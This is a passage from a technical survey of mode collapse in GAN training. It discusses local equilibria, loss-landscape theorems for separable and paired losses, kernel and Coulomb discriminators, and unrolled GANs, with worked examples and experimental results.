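Here η limits how far a player may move, and ε limits how much it may gain by moving. Every Nash equilibrium satisfies the definition, even with ε = 0.

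Kodali and colleagues take mode collapse to mean many-to-one mapping, as Goodfellow does, and hypothesise that it results from the game converging to a bad local equilibrium. They did not prove this or check whether a collapsed pair of networks satisfies the definition of a local equilibrium. They support the hypothesis with an analogy to ordinary non-convex optimisation, where gradient descent can stop in a poor local minimum, and with an observation about the discriminator's slope.

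### Does ordinary training reach a local equilibrium?

Their claim that training converges at all relies on *Efficient Regret Minimization in Non-Convex Games* (Hazan, Singh and Zhang, 2017), which replaced regret with a quantity that a player can keep small even when the losses are not convex. At each round, the player averages its last w loss functions. Its local regret is the sum, over all rounds, of the squared norm of the gradient of that average at the player's current position. Low local regret means that the player is usually at a point where a small move would hardly improve its average result against the opponent's recent play.

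The achievable local regret depends strongly on the window w. Hazan and colleagues proved that a suitable sequence of losses can force any method to have a local regret of at least about T/(8w²). In their construction, the loss in some rounds is x or −x, depending on a coin toss, so the player cannot prepare for it. At w = 1 this bound grows in proportion to T, and the typical gradient never becomes small. Their algorithm matches the bound up to a constant. After each round, it takes gradient steps on the windowed average until the gradient is smaller than δ/w, where δ is a chosen tolerance. Its local regret is then at most (δ + 2L)²T/w², where L is the largest slope the losses can have.

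If both players use this algorithm, then at some round they reach a *smoothed* local equilibrium, meaning that each player's gradient is small when averaged over the opponent's last w moves. For long runs, the two bounds together limit this averaged gradient to about √2(δ + 2L)/w. When w = 1, this bound is at least 2.8L, but no gradient can exceed L, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

Ordinary GAN training corresponds to w = 1. Hazan and colleagues note this, and add that GAN players usually take turns, whereas the players in their analysis move simultaneously. Larger windows correspond to keeping a store of past discriminators, a known way to stabilise training. Kodali and colleagues allowed for two outcomes: training approximately reaches a local equilibrium, or the updates cycle. They based their explanation of mode collapse on the first outcome. The lower bound does not rule out a local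 equilibrium, since a real discriminator does not act at random, but the theorem gives no reason to expect one.

Even with a large window, reaching a smoothed local equilibrium would not quite show that training has settled into a local equilibrium. In the xy game, if the window is as long as one orbit, the opponent's average move is zero and both averaged gradients vanish. Every point on the orbit then counts as a smoothed local equilibrium, even though the players circle forever. A small gradient also does not imply a local minimum of a player's loss, because the gradient is also zero at a local maximum.

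Later theory suggests that the choice between settling and cycling is too simple. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *The Limit Points of (Optimistic) Gradient Descent in Min-Max Optimization*, showed that gradient descent–ascent, the method that GAN training approximates, can have stable resting points that are not local min-max solutions. *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms* (2020) showed that a wide range of methods can also converge to sets that contain no critical point. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, found GAN games without any local Nash equilibrium, so training in those games has no such equilibrium to settle into. In support of the hypothesis, Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2019), in *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent*, constructed games in which training reaches a spurious equilibrium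 from a set of starting points with positive measure. Training can therefore get trapped without an exceptionally unlucky start, though these games are much simpler than a GAN built from two deep networks.

One experiment suggests that collapse can occur away from a local equilibrium. *Second-Order Algorithms for Finding Local Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) reports training a GAN on a one-dimensional mixture of four Gaussians. Gradient descent–ascent fitted only two of the Gaussians. Two methods that look for local Nash equilibria found all four, although one of the methods got worse with further training. If local equilibria were typically collapsed, methods that look for them should be prone to collapse. But the experiment is tiny, and finding a good equilibrium does not show that there were no bad ones.

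### Two regions and one generator

The clearest example of a bad local equilibrium is the earlier case of two equal, distant clusters, where the generator reproduces one perfectly and ignores the other. In *Coulomb GANs*, Unterthiner, Nessler and colleagues (2017) call the covered region C₁ and the missing one C₂.

The optimal discriminator outputs 1/3 throughout C₁ and 1 in C₂. It is already optimal against this generator, so it does not change. The generator doesn't change either, because it learns only from the discriminator's slope at its own samples, and that slope is zero throughout C₁. The generator would do far better with some samples in C₂, but the gradient at its current samples doesn't reflect this.

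The arrangement also corrects small disturbances. If the generator overfills part of C₁ by 10%, the optimal discriminator's output there drops to 0.5/(0.5 + 1.1), or 0.31. Where the generator underfills by 10%, the output rises to 0.36. Once the discriminator has adjusted, samples move from the crowded part to the sparse one. If a sample strays just outside C₁, the discriminator learns to recognise it as generated and pushes it back. Unterthiner and colleagues conclude that training has converged, apart from random fluctuations.

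This equilibrium is bad for the generator, which is trained to minimize J. J is about −0.95 here and −1.39 when the generator matches the data. Two equilibria could not have different values in a convex–concave game.

The same reasoning covers any split between the regions. If the generator puts 70% of its samples in C₁ and 30% in C₂, the discriminator's best outputs are 0.42 and 0.63, again constant within each region. There is therefore a range of equilibria, from ignoring C₂ completely to ignoring C₁ completely. The correct split lies within this range, but nothing pulls the generator towards it.

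But the example depends on the discriminator's scores in places where there are no samples. J does not depend on those scores, so many discriminators are equally optimal. If the score just outside C₁ is below 1/3, the pair is a local equilibrium. But if a smooth network's score rises steadily from 1/3 at the edge of C₁ towards 1 at C₂, the generator can lower its loss by moving samples at the edge outward, so the pair is not a local equilibrium. The stability argument also assumes that the discriminator responds quickly. Against a frozen discriminator, the generator could move all its samples to one point in C₁ without increasing its loss.

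### Why a little probability cannot cross the gap

The generator cannot escape by moving 1% of its probability straight to C₂, because its samples have to cross the gap. Unterthiner and colleagues explain this by distinguishing a small change in the distribution from a small change in the generator.

If the generator sends a fraction ε of its samples to C₂, at a distance d, its new distribution gets arbitrarily close to the old one as ε shrinks. The new generator function does not get close to the old one, because the output of at least one noise vector moves by d or more. A smaller ε reduces the number of outputs that must move, but not how far each must move. A single gradient step changes the generator function too little to move an output that far.

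Suppose the discriminator has learned to reject samples in the gap. The generator's loss for a single sample is then as follows.

| Position of the sample | D | Minimax loss, log(1 − D) | Non-saturating loss, −log D |
|---|---|---|---|
| In C₁ | 1/3 | −0.41 | 1.10 |
| In the gap | 0 | 0 | infinite |
| In C₂ | 1 | minus infinity | 0 |

Both losses are lower in C₂ than at the start, but both rise on the way there, and this barrier is higher for the non-saturating loss. With an imperfect discriminator, all the infinite values become finite, but a barrier remains wherever the discriminator scores the gap below 1/3.

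This argument is about functions, and Unterthiner and colleagues separate it from the further difficulties that arise when neural networks have to represent those functions. Determining whether collapsed networks are local minima in their weights requires theorems about the loss landscape.

They also tried to remove the bad equilibria. Their Coulomb GAN trains the discriminator to predict a potential like that of an electric field, in which real points attract generated ones and generated points repel each other, at any distance. They proved that, in the space of functions, its only local Nash equilibrium is the one where the generator matches the data. On a mixture of 25 Gaussians, it covered every component in roughly the right proportions. On celebrity faces, it reached an FID of 9.3, against 12.5 for the better of two DCGAN runs and 4.2 for a Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty and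 a more advanced network. Batches of 1,024 faces contained duplicates about half of the time, which is within the range that Lin, Khetan and colleagues measured for DCGAN. Removing the bad equilibria in theory therefore helped a great deal on the mixture, where the modes were known, but much less clearly on photographs. The new loss also changes what the generator learns from at every stage of training, so its success on the mixture is not a clean test of the hypothesis.

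### Sharp gradients around real points

Kodali and colleagues looked for signs of a bad equilibrium in a simple GAN whose generator and discriminator each had one hidden layer. They trained it on MNIST digits and tracked the Inception Score over time. Ordinary training collapsed severely even on this easy task. During collapse, the discriminator often had sharp gradients around some real data points. This observation led them to propose DRAGAN, a gradient penalty that limits the discriminator's slope near real data. They also suggested that randomness in training sometimes helps the networks escape a bad equilibrium.

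Thanh-Tung, Tran and Venkatesh (2019), in *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks*, explained where such gradients could come from. A discriminator learns from finite samples, and a finite set of real points and a finite set of generated points almost never share a point, even if the two distributions are identical. The discriminator can thus always learn to tell them apart. Suppose it keeps the score of a real point x at least ε above that of a generated point y. Somewhere on the line between them, its slope must be at least

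ε / ‖x − y‖

which grows without limit as y approaches x. With ε = 0.1 and a distance of 0.01, the slope is at least 10. The generator follows the average gradient over a batch, so one such pair can outweigh all the others. The update then drags many samples in the direction of x, and the generator collapses towards a real point.

This mechanism does not require an equilibrium. Thanh-Tung and colleagues also argued that if the two networks learn at the same rate and take a fixed number of steps each, the discriminator cannot keep its advantage as the samples improve. In their experiments on synthetic data, exploding gradients came and went under these conditions but persisted when the discriminator learned faster. Temporary episodes of collapse fit this account better than they fit a stable bad equilibrium.

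The sharp gradients are hard to reconcile with the two-region example, where the discriminator is flat throughout both regions. The example uses the theoretically optimal discriminator, computed from the exact distributions, while the networks trained on MNIST had only samples. Thanh-Tung and colleagues found that a discriminator that has overfitted its samples can be almost flat at the training points and very steep a short distance away. Gradients measured at the real points and around them could therefore give opposite results for the same network.

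It also matters whether the discriminator's slope is measured around real data or generated samples. A steep slope around the generator's own samples would normally move them, so the generator would not be at equilibrium. A steep slope around a real point in a missing mode has no effect on the generator, so it can occur whether or not the generator is at equilibrium. Because the MNIST slope was measured around real data, it does not show that training had reached an equilibrium. It also does not show whether the sharp gradients or the collapse came first.

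### Can all the samples sit on one point?

The two-region example shows mode dropping, since the generator has full variety within C₁. The hypothesis concerns a generator that maps many noise vectors to the same output. In the extreme case, it produces a single point x₀.

Collapse to a single point x₀ cannot be a local equilibrium against an unrestricted discriminator. Real data spread smoothly over a region have zero probability of landing exactly on x₀, so the discriminator gains by lowering its score there to 0 while keeping it near 1 at the real points around it. The generator then gains by moving its output even slightly. Salimans and colleagues described how the discriminator learns that the point is generated and its gradient pushes the point somewhere else, "forever". The samples cannot spread out, because identical outputs receive identical gradients, so the networks cycle and never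 settle.

Now suppose the discriminator is smooth and has a strict local minimum at x₀. Its slope there is zero, so the generator gets no gradient. The discriminator may also be as good as its smoothness allows, in which case its own gradient vanishes too. This satisfies the condition that Hazan and colleagues use, but it fails the definition of Kodali and colleagues, because any small move would help the generator.

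Training can escape a collapsed state only if the generated samples are not perfectly identical. *Effective Dynamics of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) models the samples as a tight cluster of particles. If the discriminator's minimum lies precisely inside the cluster, the average push cancels out and each particle climbs its own local slope. The cluster splits apart and can then recover the whole target distribution. A less precise discriminator moves the whole cluster together. The number of discriminator steps per generator step therefore affects whether collapse lasts.

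A peak in the discriminator, instead of a dip, would hold the samples together. *A Mathematical Framework for Learning Probability Distributions* (2022) gives a toy model in which the generator multiplies its noise by a number a, so its outputs fill the interval from −a to a, and the discriminator has a kink at zero. With weak regularisation, training ended at a = 0, where all outputs are the same point. With stronger regularisation, it found the correct solution. The paper conjectures that collapse may happen where the discriminator's gradient is discontinuous. This conjecture fits the sharp gradients on MNIST better than the two-region example does.

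A collapsed point can be an equilibrium if the discriminator's capacity is too limited to detect the collapse. Suppose the data form two narrow clusters, and the discriminator cannot resolve details as small as a cluster's width. It then cannot distinguish a generator that produces only the centre of one cluster from one that reproduces the whole cluster. Its best output on that cluster is 1/3 in both cases, and lowering the output at the centre would also lower it on the real points nearby.

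*UCD* (2025) also attributes collapse to a discriminator that uses too few features. It argues that such a discriminator cannot supervise the generator properly, so collapse occurs and training rarely reaches a Nash equilibrium, whereas the local-equilibrium hypothesis holds that training settles into a bad one. The two positions are partly compatible, because a pair of networks stuck at a bad local equilibrium is also far from the global one, and a measure of distance from the global equilibrium cannot distinguish a stuck pair from one that is still moving.

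## Proofs that collapsed generators are local minima of the loss

Kodali and colleagues did not prove their hypothesis, and Unterthiner and colleagues gave only an informal argument for the equilibrium with two distant clusters. Sun, Fang and Schwing (2020), in *Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs*, proved that collapsed generators are local minima of the generator's loss in a simplified GAN whose discriminator is always optimal. They also showed that a different loss removes these minima.

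### Convex in densities, not in positions

Goodfellow and colleagues' convergence argument relies on the loss being convex in p_gen. Sun and colleagues point out that this convexity requires very little, because the average of any fixed function f over p_gen is linear in p_gen, however irregular f is, and the maximum of linear functions is convex. One of their examples is f(y) = sin(‖y‖⁸ + 2‖y‖³ + log(‖y‖⁴ + 1)), which has countless peaks and troughs, yet finding the density that gives f the lowest average is still a convex problem.

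In practice, an algorithm moves a finite number of samples y₁, …, yₙ. The average of f over these samples, as a function of their positions, has all the peaks and troughs of f.

Sun and colleagues split learning into "macro-learning", which moves whole groups of samples to the right clusters, and "micro-learning", which adjusts the distribution inside a cluster. Where samples fill a cluster densely, small moves can produce almost any small change in density, so the convexity describes micro-learning fairly well. It describes macro-learning poorly because samples there have to cross gaps, and when macro-learning fails, the generator misses a mode.

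They therefore studied the empirical loss, which compares n data points x₁, …, xₙ with n generated samples:

φ(Y) = max over D of (1/2n) Σᵢ [log D(xᵢ) + log(1 − D(yᵢ))]

Here D can be any continuous function with values between 0 and 1. D is re-optimized every time the samples move, and each sample can move independently. The factor 1/2n makes φ half the value function V.

### Two data points and two samples

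Suppose the data are two points, x₁ and x₂, and the generator produces two samples. An unrestricted discriminator can give a score near 0 to any sample that is not exactly on a data point, and a score near 1 to any data point with no sample on it. Both contribute log 1 = 0 to the loss. Only samples exactly on a data point affect the loss, which leaves four cases.

If each data point has one sample, the best score at both points is ½, so all four terms are log ½ and φ = −log 2 ≈ −0.693.

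If both generated samples are at x₁, the discriminator must give the same score to one real point and two generated points. Its best score is 1/3, which gives φ = ¼[log ⅓ + 2 log ⅔] = −0.477.

If one sample is on x₁ and the other is on neither data point, only two terms are log ½, so φ = −0.347. If neither sample is on a data point, φ = 0.

The generator is trained to minimize φ, which is lower with both samples on x₁ than with one there and one in empty space. The second sample on x₁ forces the discriminator to lower its score there from 1/2 to 1/3, so it classifies the real point less accurately.

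This makes the collapsed state a strict local minimum, meaning that every small move raises the loss. If one sample moves away from x₁, however slightly, φ jumps from −0.477 to −0.347. If both move, it jumps to 0. For full recovery, a sample has to move from x₁ to x₂, and φ stays at −0.347 or higher until it arrives. The barrier is therefore 0.131 high.

The collapsed state is the example of two distant clusters with each cluster shrunk to a point. The discriminator again outputs 1/3 and 1, and −0.477 is half the value of J in that example.

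### A loss that compares samples in pairs

Sun and colleagues blame the barrier on the discriminator's use of a single decision boundary for all generated samples. A paired loss instead compares each real point with one particular generated sample. Jolicoeur-Martineau had already proposed such a loss, the relativistic pairing GAN (RpGAN). With f as the discriminator's raw score and σ as the logistic function, its logarithmic version is

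φ_pair(Y) = max over f of (1/n) Σᵢ log σ(f(xᵢ) − f(yᵢ))

The loss depends only on the differences in score. The pair (xᵢ, yᵢ) contributes 0 if the discriminator can score xᵢ far above yᵢ, and log ½ if the two scores have to be equal.

When both samples are on x₁, the first pair is x₁ and itself, so the difference is zero for every f. The second pair is x₂ and x₁, which the discriminator can separate. The total is ½ log ½ = −0.347. If the second sample leaves x₁, the discriminator can still separate the second pair, so the loss stays at −0.347 until the sample reaches x₂ and then falls to −0.693.

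| State of the two samples | Separable loss | Paired loss |
|---|---|---|
| One on each data point | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| Both on the same data point | −0.477 | −0.347 |
| One on a data point, one elsewhere | −0.347 | −0.347 or 0 |
| Neither on a data point | 0 | 0 |

The paired loss for a single match depends on the pairing. It is −0.347 if the generated sample matches the real point it is paired with. If y₁ instead matches x₂ and y₂ matches no real point, the discriminator can rank x₁ above x₂ and x₂ above y₂, so both pairs contribute 0.

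Pairing removes the barrier because crowding no longer benefits the generator. However, the loss is flat along the path out of the collapsed state, so gradient descent has no slope to follow.

### The theorem for separable losses

For general n, a separable loss has the form

max over f of Σᵢ [h₁(f(xᵢ)) + h₂(−f(yᵢ))]

where h₁ and h₂ are fixed functions of one number. The standard GAN uses h₁(t) = h₂(t) = −log(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Let ξ(m) be the best total the discriminator can get at a data point with m samples on it:

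ξ(m) = max over t of [h₁(t) + m·h₂(−t)]

For the standard GAN, ξ(0), ξ(1), ξ(2) and ξ(3) are 0, −1.386, −1.910 and −2.249. The empirical loss is the sum of ξ(mᵢ) over all data points, divided by 2n.

Theorem 1 has four conditions:

- The data points are distinct.
- h₁ and h₂ both have a maximum (or least upper bound) of 0.
- ξ(m) > m·ξ(1) for m ≥ 2, so samples on the same data point lower the loss by less than samples on separate ones.
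- ξ(m) < ξ(m − 1), so each extra sample on a data point still lowers the loss a little.

The loss is then lowest only when every data point has exactly one sample. Any other arrangement with all the samples on data points is a strict local minimum with a higher loss. There are nⁿ ways to assign n samples to n data points, and n! of them are optimal, which leaves nⁿ − n! bad minima. That is 2 for n = 2, 21 for n = 3 and nearly ten billion for n = 10.

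The proof is that a small enough move can take a sample off a data point but cannot bring it to another. At least one mᵢ therefore falls and none rises, so the loss goes up.

The huge number of minima is weak evidence of how severe mode collapse is, because each xᵢ is a single data point, not a mode. In a large dataset, a typical assignment misses about 37% of the data points but still reaches every sizeable mode. Many of the minima are also shallow. If two samples share a data point and one moves away, the loss rises by only 0.26/n, which is 0.131 for two data points and 0.00026 for a thousand.

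Sun and colleagues modeled modes more realistically by letting data points repeat, with a share α at one location and the rest at another. Every division of the generated samples between the two locations is then a strict local minimum, but only the correct division is optimal. With 100 samples, there are 101 such minima, at most one of which is optimal.

The height of the barrier here depends on how many samples cross together. Suppose 100 samples are all on one of two equal clusters. If one leaves, the loss rises by 0.002. If 50 leave together, it rises by 0.131, the same as with two points. A neural generator's weights are shared by all its outputs, so it usually moves many samples at once, and the larger figure is probably more relevant.

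Sun and colleagues also predicted that collapse would be harder to escape when the clusters are unequal, because the loss at the collapsed state is −0.561 for α = 2/3, lower than the −0.477 for equal clusters. They measured depth from the state with no matches, but the samples need not pass through that state. If only the third of the samples needed in the smaller cluster leaves the larger one, the loss rises to −0.462. The barrier is then 0.099, lower than for equal clusters, so their prediction depends on which route the samples take.

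They list the least-squares and hinge losses as further cases of Theorem 1. The least-squares loss meets the conditions, since ξ(m) = −m/(m + 1), but the hinge loss, with h₁(t) = h₂(t) = −max(0, 1 − t), does not. Its ξ(m) is −2 for every m ≥ 1, because a discriminator that scores the point at −1 incurs no loss on the generated samples there, however many there are. A surplus sample can therefore move to an uncovered data point without increasing the loss. In this model the hinge loss has no barriers of this kind even though it is separable, so pairing is not the only way to remove them.

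### The theorem for paired losses

Theorem 2 covers losses of the form (1/n) Σᵢ h(f(xᵢ) − f(yᵢ)), maximised over f. It assumes that h is concave, with a least upper bound of 0 and h(0) < 0, and that the data points are again distinct. The lowest loss is h(0), which the generator reaches only by putting one sample on each data point. From any other arrangement, there is a continuous path to such a solution along which the loss never rises, so the loss has no bad basins.

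The proof turns the arrangement into a graph with an arrow from each data point xᵢ to the location of its partner yᵢ. Every data point has exactly one outgoing arrow, so following the arrows leads either into a loop or to a location with no data point.

Around a loop, the score differences add up to zero. Because h is concave, setting them all to zero is optimal for the discriminator, so each data point on the loop contributes h(0). The other data points lie on branches, where the discriminator can raise the score at each step away from the end, so that every pair contributes 0. For the logarithmic version, the loss is therefore −(log 2)/n times the number of data points on loops.

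The proof improves an arrangement by taking a data point that is not on a loop and moving its partner onto it. The loss stays constant while the partner moves and falls by (log 2)/n when it arrives, because the data point then forms a loop by itself. Repeating this at most n times gives full recovery. On a line, a sample may have to pass through other data points on the way, and the proof treats that case separately.

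The Wasserstein GAN also fits the paired form, with h(t) = t, but Theorem 2 does not apply because this h has no upper bound. The Wasserstein critic's slope must be limited, so computing the loss requires solving a small linear programme even for two data points. Sun and colleagues left the Wasserstein GAN's loss landscape as an open problem.

### From sample positions to network weights

Training changes the samples' positions only by adjusting the generator's weights, so Sun and colleagues extended both theorems to networks under three extra assumptions. The discriminator must be able to give any scores to any 2n distinct points. The generator must be able to send its n noise vectors to any n positions. Any continuous path of the samples must be produced by some continuous path of the generator's weights.

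With a separable loss, there are then at least nⁿ − n! settings of the generator's weights from which every route to the best solution first goes uphill. With a paired loss, there are no such settings among those the assumptions cover.

Very wide networks meet these assumptions. If the last hidden layer has at least n units in the generator and 2n in the discriminator, and the activation function is smooth, like the sigmoid, the result holds for almost all weights. For the 70,000 images in MNIST, that would mean 70,000 and 140,000 units, far wider than the networks people train on it. The theorems also keep the n noise vectors fixed, whereas training draws new ones at every step.

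The extension therefore shows that sharing weights does not by itself remove the bad basins, but not that generators of ordinary size have them. Even without a barrier, gradient descent is not guaranteed to escape collapse.

### A local minimum of a divergence

Because the discriminator is always optimal, the identity that links V to the JSD gives the empirical loss for a standard GAN as φ = JSD − log 2, where the JSD compares the n data points with the n samples. Theorem 1 is therefore about local minima of the JSD. In the two-point case, the JSD is 0 for full recovery, 0.216 for the collapsed state, 0.347 for one match and log 2 for no matches.

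This removes much of the contrast Kodali and colleagues drew between their account and the divergence account. The finite sets of real and generated points overlap only where points coincide exactly, so the distance between them does not affect the loss, just as in Arjovsky and colleagues' example of parallel lines. The collapsed states are isolated low points on a flat surface, so no slope leads into or out of them.

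Because of the same flatness, a generator that matched p_data perfectly would have an empirical loss of 0, the same as one that outputs static, since it would almost never reproduce a training image exactly. A generator that has memorised the training set would have the lowest loss. Sun and colleagues reply that a continuous generator that maps its fixed noise vectors to the training points would map new noise vectors to new points nearby.

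But the barrier does not depend on the flatness. If each data point becomes a small cluster with a smooth density, the jumps turn into slopes, but samples still have to cross the gap, and the barrier for moving half of them is still 0.131. The generated samples overlap completely with the real data in the covered cluster, so disjoint supports cannot explain why they stay there. Arjovsky and Bottou's perfect-discriminator argument therefore does not apply to a generator that has already learned one mode, while the local-minimum argument does.

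The theorem also does not prove Kodali and colleagues' claim about training. Their definition of a local equilibrium holds the discriminator fixed while the generator changes slightly, but in Sun and colleagues' loss the discriminator responds fully to every change. Whether the collapsed state is also a local equilibrium depends on the discriminator's scores between the data points, as in the example with two clusters.

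Sun and colleagues infer that the collapsed pair attracts joint training and is hard to escape. One of their small training runs on two-cluster data got stuck near it. They concede that random batches, unequal numbers of updates, wide networks, long training and well-chosen learning rates can weaken the effect.

### Smooth discriminators and approximate collapse

In *Instability and Local Minima in GAN Training with Kernel Discriminators*, Becker, Pandit and colleagues (2022) analysed a smooth discriminator that is updated by gradient steps instead of being set directly to its optimum. They used a smooth discriminator because one that can score two neighbouring points in completely different ways is unrealistic.

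Their discriminator is a sum of bumps. Each bump is a kernel K, a function that falls with distance, such as the Gaussian exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), where σ is the kernel width. Every training step adds a bump at each real point, subtracts one at each generated sample, and shrinks the whole sum slightly by an amount that depends on a constant λ. The generated samples move uphill on the discriminator.

They assumed that the real points are so far apart, relative to σ, that each sample responds to at most one of them. The behaviour around a real point then depends on Δ, the probability of the real point minus the total probability of the samples near it. If all these samples are exactly on the real point, the discriminator settles at (Δ/λ)·K, centred on that point. When Δ is positive, this is a peak, which holds the samples in place. When two or more samples together have more probability than the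 real point, Δ is negative and the discriminator has a dip there, so the samples move away. With equal numbers of real points and samples, all equally likely, the only stable arrangement on the real points has one sample on each.

Exact collapse onto a data point, which is a strict local minimum in Theorem 1, is therefore unstable with a smooth discriminator. But Becker and colleagues proved that a group of samples can still settle near the data point, at a distance proportional to σ, as long as the group is not too large relative to the number of dimensions. They call this "approximate mode collapse".

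A small example shows the balance. Take two distant real points and two samples, each with probability ½, and place the samples on opposite sides of the first real point at distance r. If the discriminator has fully adjusted, the part of the generator's loss that depends on r is proportional to

−½·exp(−r²/2σ²) + ¼·exp(−2r²/σ²)

The first term draws the samples towards the real point and the second pushes them apart. Their total is lowest at r = 0.68σ. Small displacements do not lower it, so both samples stay there and the other real point has no samples near it.

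Becker and colleagues conclude that such states are stable in joint training if the steps are small enough. Their proof equates the curvature of the discriminator at a sample with the curvature of the loss, but this omits the dip that the sample creates in the discriminator. When the dip is included, stability also requires the discriminator to learn fast enough relative to the generator. Otherwise, a sample can move out of its dip before the discriminator adjusts.

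The dips also explain a different failure. *Local Convergence of Gradient Descent-Ascent for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2023) uses the same model, in which samples are attracted to the real point and repelled by all of their earlier positions, though less strongly by older ones. A sample that is out of range of all real points is repelled only by its own past positions. Becker and colleagues proved that such a sample can travel away in a straight line at constant speed.

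The experiments used 4 real points on a circle and 10 on a sphere in ten dimensions, with 100 runs for each kernel width. Failures were most common with narrow kernels. Some samples drifted away, and at the narrowest widths the samples could end up further from the data than they started. In a run with σ = 0.6, two samples ended at the same real point. Very wide kernels instead caused large oscillations, because the discriminator could hardly distinguish nearby points.

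When the discriminator has fully adjusted, the generator's loss in this model is proportional to the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures the difference between two distributions through a kernel. Near a real point, the MMD has useful gradients, which lead the samples into the collapsed state. Mode collapse can therefore be a local minimum of a divergence even if the gradient does not vanish beforehand.

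### The Coulomb GAN's guarantee

The Gaussian kernel traps samples because it has a short range, so a distant real point exerts almost no pull. The Coulomb GAN of Unterthiner and colleagues uses the same kind of loss with a long-range kernel. If ρ = p_data − p_gen, its discriminator learns the potential

Φ(a) = ∫ ρ(b)·k(a, b) db, with k(a, b) = (‖a − b‖² + ε²)^(−d/2)

and the generator lowers the energy F = ½ ∫ ρ(a)Φ(a) da. In m dimensions, setting d = m − 2 and ε = 0 gives the Coulomb kernel of electrostatics. The small constant ε keeps the force finite when two samples meet.

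By their Theorem 1, if d ≤ m − 2 and the samples move freely down the energy, p_gen converges to p_data. The proof follows the points where the two densities differ most. If ε is small enough, the field at such a point always reduces the difference, because the immediate surroundings have the strongest influence. The largest difference then shrinks at least as fast as 1/(λt + c), where t is time and λ and c are positive constants.

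This implies their Theorem 2, that matching the data is the only local Nash equilibrium. The discriminator's loss is a squared error, which is convex in D, so a discriminator that no small change can improve must equal Φ. The generator then descends F, whose only local minimum is where the generator matches the data.

The generator therefore cannot rest on one of two distant clusters.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that samples move freely. Unterthiner and colleagues justify it by assuming a sufficiently complex generator, which is close to what Sun and colleagues need to extend their theorems to network weights. They acknowledge that real networks may still get stuck because of limited capacity or poor optimisation.

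The theorem is also about smooth densities, and finite sets of samples can behave differently. *On the global convergence of Wasserstein gradient flow of the Coulomb discrepancy* (2023) proves that, for the exact Coulomb kernel, the energy has no local minimum except the global one, but leaves open whether the samples always reach it. According to *Quantitative Convergence of Wasserstein Gradient Flows of Kernel Mean Discrepancies* (2026), separate points cannot form a local minimum under the Coulomb interaction either, because Earnshaw's theorem in electrostatics rules out stable arrangements of point charges.

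Unterthiner and colleagues did not use the exact kernel, however, because it is numerically unstable for large m. They set d = 3 for images with thousands of dimensions. In the example of two samples and two distant real points, this kernel traps the samples again. They come to rest 0.35ε on either side of the first real point because the distant one pulls too weakly to dislodge them. Theorem 1 does not rule this out, because it requires ε to be small compared with the detail in the densities, and single points have no width.

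The potential is also difficult to learn. Unterthiner and colleagues first tried to compute it directly from each batch, but the estimates varied too much. If a batch contained no real data from some mode, the field drove away all the samples correctly placed there. A discriminator network averages over many batches, but it has to learn slowly enough to do so accurately, and the generator has to learn more slowly still. The discriminator must also represent a very uneven function in a space with thousands of dimensions. Larger discriminators always seemed to improve the results. Coulomb GANs produced meaningless blends of different modes slightly more often than other GANs.

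## Explanations from cycling, weak discriminators and connected generators

Sun, Becker and their colleagues analysed collapsed states in which a generator can come to rest. In small experiments, though, a collapsed generator often cycles between modes, producing one for a while and then another, but never both at once. Kodali and colleagues set cycling aside when they explained mode collapse, while other researchers treat it as the main explanation. Two more accounts also don't rely on bad local equilibria. One attributes collapse to discriminators that are too small to detect a lack of variety, and the other to generators that cannot split their noise cleanly between separate clusters.

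### The order of min and max

The ideal generator solves min_G max_D V(D, G). Each candidate generator is evaluated against its optimal discriminator, so omitting a mode increases its loss. In the reversed problem, max_D min_G V(D, G), the generator is optimized against a fixed discriminator, and it does best by mapping every noise vector to the point the discriminator scores highest. Goodfellow suggests that mode collapse may come from this difference. Simultaneous gradient steps do not clearly favour either order, but in practice they often behave as if they were solving the reversed problem.

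In the idealised game, the value is the same whichever player moves last. Let s be the discriminator's highest score. A generator that puts everything on that point brings V down to E_data[log D] + log(1 − s), which is at most log s + log(1 − s). The discriminator does best with s = ½, which gives −2 log 2, the same value as when the generator matches the data. But the order matters for variety, because a generator that moves last never gains from varying its outputs. Against a discriminator that outputs ½ everywhere, a generator with a single output does as well as one that matches the data. Against a discriminator with one highest point, a generator that produces only that point does better than one that matches the data.

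Goodfellow also gives two reasons to think the JSD does not cause mode collapse. GANs whose loss approximates KL(p_data ‖ p_gen), which penalises missing modes severely, still collapse, and generators often produce fewer modes than the JSD would favour.

### Anticipating the discriminator's reply

Metz and colleagues turned this idea into a training method. The best generator for a fixed discriminator always outputs a single point, so they describe every ordinary generator step as a partial collapse towards that point. The discriminator then lowers its score there, and the generator moves elsewhere. Whether this process converges depends on how fast each network changes.

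Their unrolled GAN includes the discriminator's reply in the generator's loss. Let θ be the generator's parameters and ψ the discriminator's. Let ψ_K be the parameters that the discriminator would reach after K further gradient steps against the current generator. The generator minimises V(θ, ψ_K), and its gradient is

∂V/∂θ + (∂V/∂ψ_K) · (dψ_K/dθ)

The left-hand term is the usual gradient, computed with the updated discriminator. The right-hand term measures how the discriminator's updates would change if the generator's parameters changed. If the generator bunches its samples, the updates lower their scores, and this term includes that effect in the generator's current gradient. The term disappears when K = 0, because there are no updates, and also when K is very large, because the discriminator is then at its optimum and ∂V/∂ψ_K is zero.

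In the xy game, ordinary gradient steps make the players orbit the equilibrium. If the x player's update accounts for one opponent step of size η, its loss becomes x(y + ηx), with slope y + 2ηx. The extra 2ηx term always pulls x towards zero, so for small updates the orbit becomes an inward spiral.

On a ring of eight Gaussians, the ordinary GAN of Metz and colleagues moved from mode to mode and never put much probability on more than one at a time. With ten unrolling steps, the generator spread out quickly and converged to the data. This is the clearest demonstration of mode hopping, but it does not always happen in ordinary training. On a similar ring, the ordinary GAN of Lin, Khetan and colleagues covered an average of 6.3 of the eight modes.

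Metz and colleagues also counted modes on Stacked MNIST, with a discriminator a quarter or half the size of the generator:

| Unrolling steps | Modes covered, quarter-size D | Reverse KL, quarter-size D | Modes covered, half-size D | Reverse KL, half-size D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.6 | 5.99 | 628.0 | 2.58 |
| 1 | 65.4 | 5.91 | 523.6 | 2.44 |
| 5 | 236.4 | 4.67 | 732.0 | 1.66 |
| 10 | 327.2 | 4.66 | 817.4 | 1.43 |

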